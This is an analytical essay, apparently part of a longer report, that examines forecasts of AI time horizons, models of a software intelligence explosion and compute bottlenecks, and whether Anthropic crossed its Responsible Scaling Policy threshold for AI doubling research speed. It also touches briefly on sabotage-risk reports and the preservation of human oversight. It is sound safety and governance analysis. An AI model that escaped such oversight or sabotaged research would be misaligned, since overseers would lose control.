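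| First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter | 48-fold | 1.9-million-fold |

The 7-month trend was clearly too slow. The other three are harder to separate, since the measured 27-fold increase compares results on different sets of tasks and could easily be off by a factor of two. The last two rows are almost identical in November 2026, but twenty months later they differ by a factor of more than 800, and a few months after that one of them reaches infinity.

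So a forecast can be nearly right for 20 months even if its structure is wrong. In titotal's table, steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate reaches Jurkovic's target in mid-2027, within a few months of Lifland's original median. If a superhuman coder arrived that summer, it would seem to confirm the AI 2027 model, but a forecast of simple exponential growth at the 2024–25 rate would have been about as accurate.

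The current doubling time is a better test than the level. Under the 10% rule, it should have fallen to 2.5 months by November 2026, but METR's figure is 3.6. Early in the year, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. It attributed this pace to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that was a sizeable part of their computing budget. METR's figure so far shows neither this slowdown nor the acceleration expected under the 10% rule. But an estimate fitted to many months of data would be slow to show either, so this counts against the 10% rule without refuting it.

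The central superexponential curve in titotal's table has done worse. It projected an 80% horizon of 250 hours by mid-2026, but no public model has yet gone much beyond a tenth of that, even at a 50% success rate.

Some researchers think the acceleration has begun for software that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that an AI can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes in such software, so beyond some task length each doubling becomes easier. This mechanism for shrinking doublings is more specific than the one Lifland and Kokotajlo offered. However, it requires something to check against, which much of a research engineer's work lacks. METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

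Whether AI 2027 looks accurate also depends on what it is compared with. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, based on METR's estimate of how much research at Anthropic had sped up. Twelve days later, Naam (2026) compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those in the companies' data.

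A 110-fold error in the level matters less than it sounds, because it amounts to about seven doublings. It would delay the 250-hour target by about 31 months under steady 4.5-month doubling, and by only eight months under the 10% rule. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. If that slower growth continues, the doubling time is wrong for real work, and neither version's forecast would hold.

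### Acting on a date like this

titotal's advice was to make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree, and add that such plans must also survive a very early date. They argue that some decisions depend on a forecast whether or not anyone writes one down, and give the example of choosing whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades.

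Modest preparation for superhuman coders makes sense whether the probability that they arrive by the end of 2027 is 55% or 30%. But a student might be willing to give up law school only if superhuman coders were more likely than not to arrive by then. Using Lifland's inputs, that student would have turned down the place in April 2025 and accepted it after the corrections, even though the corrections contained no new information about AI.

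## Whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating

For AI 2027's superexponential runs, the forecasters chose to make each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the last. Other researchers have tried to derive such a figure from how research works, to find out whether AI that does the work of AI researchers would speed progress up once or keep speeding it up. They call continued acceleration without extra computing hardware a *software intelligence explosion*.

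### The loop and the number r

Software here means everything that improves an AI system apart from more computing power, such as better algorithms, data and training methods. Better software lets a company run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and their research improves the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if AI could do the job at today's running costs, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ.

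But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between these two effects depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time total research input to date doubles.

Suppose r is 0.8. One doubling of software then takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 doublings of cumulative research, so each doubling of software needs 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as much new research as the last. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good also supplies twice as much labour. The next doubling therefore takes 2.4 ÷ 2, or about 1.19, times as long. In general,

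length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |

The loop exists in all three rows, but whether it keeps accelerating depends only on the size of r. When r is 1.2, even an unlimited number of doublings would take just over nine months. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because computers have physical limits.

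The formula also assumes that research benefits from each improvement immediately. But a company may have to train a new model first, which can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite by some date unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If that time stays fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential.

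Automation could speed up software progress substantially even if r is below 1. Suppose software has been doubling every three months, and automation suddenly makes progress eight times as fast. If r is 0.8, progress then gradually slows, returning to its old pace after 12 doublings. Those doublings take about 14 months, instead of the 36 they would have taken at the old pace.

### Simulating the jump and what follows

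In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating once AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and Tom Houlden then simulated how far this acceleration would go, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

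| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 10⁶-fold | 10¹¹-fold | 10¹⁶-fold |
| Increase in pace from doubling the labour | 11% | 23% | 52% |

The last input accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and needing computers for experiments. The formula above assumed an increase of 100%. In the simulation, r also falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit.

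Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating for at least a while after the initial jump. That estimate follows almost entirely from the range they chose for r. A value drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6 is above 1 in 58% of cases. With an equally wide range and a median of 0.8, the figure would be 40%.

Davidson and Houlden reach the median of 1.2 by adjusting a figure from computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double that figure because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raise it again, to about 4, for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past gains depended on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because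 returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

The first doubling is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 gives a final median of 1.0, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. Choosing the lower estimate for this one adjustment is therefore enough to bring the median down to the threshold.

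The main results are less sensitive to r than this suggests. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The last column shows the odds if the initial speed-up came from the same range but the pace then stayed constant.

| AI progress | Time taken | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
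|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the runs that speed up and those that slow down roughly cancel out, so a single jump gives about the same odds. The last two rows depend much more on r. Even a constant 32-fold speed-up, the largest in the range, produces only about five years of progress in four months.

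When every input is set to its median, r falls below 1 once software has completed a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and its limit. By then, the pace has risen by at most a third after the initial eightfold jump. The model therefore typically produces a large jump, but it produces a long runaway only if several inputs have favourable values.

The estimate of the distance to the limit is mostly guesswork. Part of it assumes that the human brain learns from far too little data for its size, by a rule for training language models. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts this assumption. The same rule implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

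### Estimates on both sides of 1

Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three fields. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models excludes 1, and it barely does. An earlier estimate for computer chess had a central value of 0.83.

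The data behind these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out neighbouring fields that also contributed ideas. They measured output by the computing power needed to *train* a model of a given quality, although the number of AI systems a company can use for research depends on the computing power needed to *run* them. Some of the progress they attributed to research may also have come from the rapid growth in computing power at the time. Correcting for this would lower r. Counting improvements made after the main training run, which most estimates leave out, would raise it.

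Even if we knew r exactly, we wouldn't know how fast progress would accelerate. Averaging the three fields gives an r of about 1.4, from which Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But their average also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%, as in Forethought's median, then with the same r each doubling takes 94% as long as the last. Progress then takes about six years to become ten times as fast, and this requires a trillionfold improvement in software.

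*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that r usually combines. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

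The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Efficiency's 7% margin is tiny compared with the spread of the four estimates combined to get the 0.92, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using only the lowest estimate would give a return of 0.1, and using only the highest would give 1.4.

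In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo simulation, both returns are above 1 in 49% of runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are too noisy to estimate that probability and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns are above 1, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%.

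The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify, because research also includes essential work between tasks that is hard to formalise. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

How much the need for human work limits progress depends on whether extra work on some research tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and people concentrate on the remaining 10%. If extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another at all, unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as fast. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, the limit is about 370 times as fast. So even if Narayanan is right that people remain a bottleneck, research could still become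 hundreds of times faster.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. If a company has a million times as much research labour but no more computers, the new researchers may mostly wait in a queue. Economists often describe such a bottleneck with the formula

pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and both are 1 today. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and C stays fixed, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). At −0.2, this ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace.

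| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) discusses the objection that limited computing power would hold back progress. Estimates of the substitution parameter between labour and capital range from about −1.2 to −0.15 for the wider economy, and one for American manufacturing plants is −0.4. If the parameter is also negative for AI research, extra labour can raise output only up to a ceiling while computing power stays fixed. Near that ceiling, extra labour hardly helps and ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress must slow down, even if the estimate of r that ignored computing power was well above 1.

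Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They usually come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but automation could raise the ratio of research labour to computing power by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early.

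Davidson also argues that the real constraint is the number of experiments, which can grow without new chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good reply, but the number of researchers was also growing fast, and their extra work may have hidden a worsening bottleneck.

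He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck would matter little at first but could stop the acceleration later.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace borrowed estimates with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used a related measure, the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Labour can replace computing power without hitting a ceiling if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. At zero, extra labour is useless without more computing power.

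Their first model gives 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and employees can readily replace each other. The second model counts experiments near the size of the largest AI models instead of raw computing power, and gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. As AI models grew, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies didn't shift their spending towards staff.

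So the same data imply either no ceiling or a very low one, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The second model requires a measurement of the number of near-frontier experiments, but this assumption fixes that number. A larger sample would help only if it included the companies' actual research budgets.

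### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if they show what works in large models. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group which studies AI trends, pointed to innovations that save little computing power in small models but a great deal in large ones. One study compared the modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ calculations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from two innovations.

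A company can therefore appear to make rapid software progress by applying a few old ideas on ever larger computers. With fixed hardware, those gains would stop, and r would be lower than past data suggest. Forethought allows for this by lowering its estimate of r from 3 to 1.7, but the true reduction could be much larger. Tadepalli reports that the study accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6 times was independent of scale.

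However, the study's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ calculations, so its result for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Better data may also explain much of recent progress, and its benefits may depend less on scale.

Another of Epoch AI's corrections raises r. Earlier estimates assumed that software became about three times as efficient each year, while the 2026 article suggests that ten times is closer. That is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6, which roughly doubles r if the estimate of research input stays the same. The article's author still thinks the bottlenecks are probably strong enough to prevent an explosion, and gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

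Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very similar event, a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. The Epoch AI author's estimate falls within that range, although the author is usually on the sceptical side of this debate and Davidson is on the other. Much of their apparent disagreement comes from whether "explosion" means any sustained acceleration or one this large.

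### What holds for any r

Progress should speed up when AI automates research, whatever r is, as long as software is still some way from its limits. If automation provides 1,000 times as much labour, the table of ceilings gives a pace anywhere from 2 to 32 times today's. For a government that wants to be ready for several years of AI progress in one year, knowing whether the pace is likely to be nearer 2 or 32 times today's matters more than knowing r.

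METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as before suggests that the loop is already operating. But a speed-up of that size could occur whether r is above or below 1.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if r, the return on efficiency, stays above 1 after allowing for fixed computing power. Some policies also depend on how far above 1 it is. For example, Tadepalli considers capping efficiency progress to keep the return at or below 1. The cap would have to lower the return by about 6% at the central estimate of 1.07, and by 60% at 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's 95% range. At 0.9, no cap would be necessary.

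To measure the bottleneck directly, a company could give its research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare their progress. The budgets would have to differ a lot. By the formula above, a team with a tenth of the usual computing power keeps 32% of its pace if ρ is 0 and 28% if ρ is −0.2, a difference that would be hard to detect. A team with a hundredth keeps 10% if ρ is 0 and 6% if ρ is −0.2.

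Epoch AI also recommends measuring software progress after the main training run, and adding and removing individual innovations in much larger training runs to see which gains depend on scale. Tadepalli's results suggest that the most valuable measurement would be how fast the cost of running leading models at a fixed level of performance is falling. Companies already have much of this information. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

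## Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up

Anthropic already publishes some information about how much AI speeds up its research, because its safety policy calls for stronger precautions if the speed-up reaches twofold. During 2026 its estimates were so close to that threshold that whether they fell above or below it depended on the method used.

### The rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if either Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

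To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

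Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. If computing power still grows threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one.

Anthropic revised the rule twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be a much lower bar. The April revision ruled out that reading. The July revision dealt with a case where AI only makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace and AI doubles it back to where it was, Anthropic doesn't count this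 as crossing the threshold, because the pace could stay constant. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in some field. METR reviewed that section of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

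Some of the evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Its argument also failed to account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. Much of the remaining evidence was private, including internal tests and, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, monitoring for signs of acceleration.

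METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR had run its own tests and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field. The conclusion could hold despite a poor survey because the model was so far from being able to automate a field.

By August there was less room for error. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that month covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs that automated research was accelerating, and considered the most serious risks still low but higher than before. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy for its models.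 A test on which every new model scores near the maximum can't show how far a model is from a threshold, so Anthropic relied more on estimates of the speed-up.

The public version of the report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

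That seems right. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 11 days of progress at the old pace, and no available method can measure AI progress that precisely. The public version reported that the threshold had not been met, but Anthropic's own result was an uncertain near miss.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models itself.

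The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of difficulty across the benchmark tasks. That distribution affects how many points a given improvement is worth. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. So the model structure matters more here than the errors in the scores, as it did in the simulation of Germany's population.

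Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Another choice is whether to allow for a one-time jump in scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph assuming that scores jumped when Anthropic built its first Mythos model and then rose along a new line. The new line was 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if the slope changed ten weeks after the jump. dprkay still thinks METR is right about the current pace, but thinks the speed-up was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

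| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump | 1.63 to 1.69 |

METR also used evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a speed-up near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. If we treat the interval around 1.9 as a probability distribution, the true figure has roughly a 40% chance of being above 2, before allowing for the other choices.

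Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5, and its documentation for a Haiku model put the figure at about 1.7. Adding recent internal models raised that figure to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that the internal ones can't. This is a good argument that something has changed, and dprkay's refit supports it, but it would be just as good if the speed-up were 1.6 instead of 2.

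### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could describe the kinds of evidence it had seen and state its main conclusions, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should.

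Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help other labs speed up. This is plausible, since a description of how a company doubled its pace would be useful to its rivals. But it also means that companies will usually be least willing to publish the best evidence about the threshold.

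METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research. One member of the METR team discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

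### Low risk and a threshold that may have been crossed

Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

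The two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. They differ in how much they depend on the estimated speed-up. The risk from the July models depends on their capabilities and safeguards. METR found in its November assessment that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. If so, that holds whether Anthropic's progress was 1.5 or 2.5 times as fast as before.

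The finding about the threshold, by contrast, depends on the exact size of the speed-up. If it was 1.5-fold, the models hadn't crossed the threshold. If it was 2.5-fold, they had, provided AI was the cause. At 1.97, the answer depends on rounding. That is why METR could firmly agree that the risk was low, but could say only that it was plausible the models had crossed the threshold.

The speed-up does affect how long the finding of low risk stays true. If the July models were a year away from being dangerous at the old pace of progress, Anthropic would close that gap in eight months at 1.5 times that pace, and in less than five at 2.5 times. Its policy allows up to six months between risk reports, so a finding of low risk that was correct when Anthropic published it could become false before the next report.

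### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the share. Of those METR quoted, one said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay points out that another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

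The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024) that Anthropic's scores may have sped up because of reasoning training rather than coding agents, as OpenAI's did a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

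This is the best objection to the claim that the threshold has been crossed, because it explains the size of the change without any contribution from AI. It also fits METR's view of late 2025. METR responds that AI has since become the main reason for the faster pace, but the evidence for this is redacted, so outsiders can't easily choose between the two explanations.

Even METR's 80% makes a difference under a strict reading of the policy. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress without AI would have been 1.18 times the old pace. Compared with that,

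1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6

which is well short of a doubling. With the same 80% share, the total speed-up would have to be about 2.7 before progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR acknowledged. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, and if that was 10% above the rate METR used, 1.9 falls to 1.7.

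In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the same assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. When she summarizes the rule, she mentions only the comparison with the fastest earlier rate, and the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible. On that reading, a figure of about two is enough. So the disagreement is partly about what the rule means, and better measurements wouldn't settle that part.

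Cotra calculates how much AI must speed up researchers' labour to double overall progress. If computing power grows as before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, though she allows a range of 2 to 3. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace for months takes still more labour. Her rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up in labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day.

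In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. The match with this figure is weak support, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The square also assumes that labour can replace computing power fairly easily. With the mild bottleneck from the previous section (ρ = −0.2), the range of 4 to 9 becomes about 4.5 to 12. Her main point still holds after these changes, which is that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in research labour if AI has improved only labour.

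### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. On 2 November it amended its prospectus to say that it might meet the threshold soon. Yang (2026), writing in Chinese for DoNews, reports that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

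Eight days later, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on evidence from the models it already had. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

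Because the policy says "observe or expect", Anthropic can treat the threshold as met before it has proof of a doubling. This is sensible for an early warning, since a company that waits for proof will already have been moving at twice the speed for months. Anthropic also doesn't have to decide whether a measurement just under 2 is close enough. If it measures 1.9 and expects further acceleration, it can expect to pass 2 without knowing the exact current figure.

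But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead Anthropic should look. Someone who was confident that AI would automate research by 2030 could have declared the threshold met in 2024. The expectation also requires a reason to think that progress will keep accelerating, which depends on whether r stays above 1. A steeper but straight line on a graph isn't evidence of continued acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts for its future models, which would show how it reached its own conclusion.

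### Whether the number binds

A fixed threshold can stop a company from deciding, once it reaches that threshold, that the risk isn't so serious after all. It also lets outsiders check whether the company has reached it. If Anthropic had promised only to respond to "significant" acceleration, METR would have had no number to compare 1.97 with, and Cotra couldn't have argued that the company had already passed the threshold.

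How much the threshold constrains Anthropic also depends on what the company must do after crossing it. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this with more flexible responses in the version it adopted in February 2026, partly because it didn't want to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

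A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which still creates some obligations for Anthropic. If a risk report covers such a model and has important redactions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That evidence would be hard to get, because competitors have unreleased models too. The policy also recommends much tighter security for any company at this level, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

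So the announcement of 10 November didn't require a pause. It also didn't make any current model "highly capable", because it was based on future models. The duty to arrange an outside review still depends on Anthropic's uncertain judgement of each model.

When a measurement is this noisy, the burden of proof matters more than the exact threshold. Suppose every estimate has an interval proportional to METR's, which runs from 21% below the central figure to 47% above it. A company that has to act unless it can rule out a doubling would act once its central estimate reached about 1.4, while one that acts only when it can establish a doubling would wait until about 2.5. The gap between those two estimates is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

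Precautions that take little effort should follow the stricter rule, and Anthropic has done this before. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it was limiting the risk from misaligned models. But Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so whether the model had crossed the threshold made little difference to what it did.

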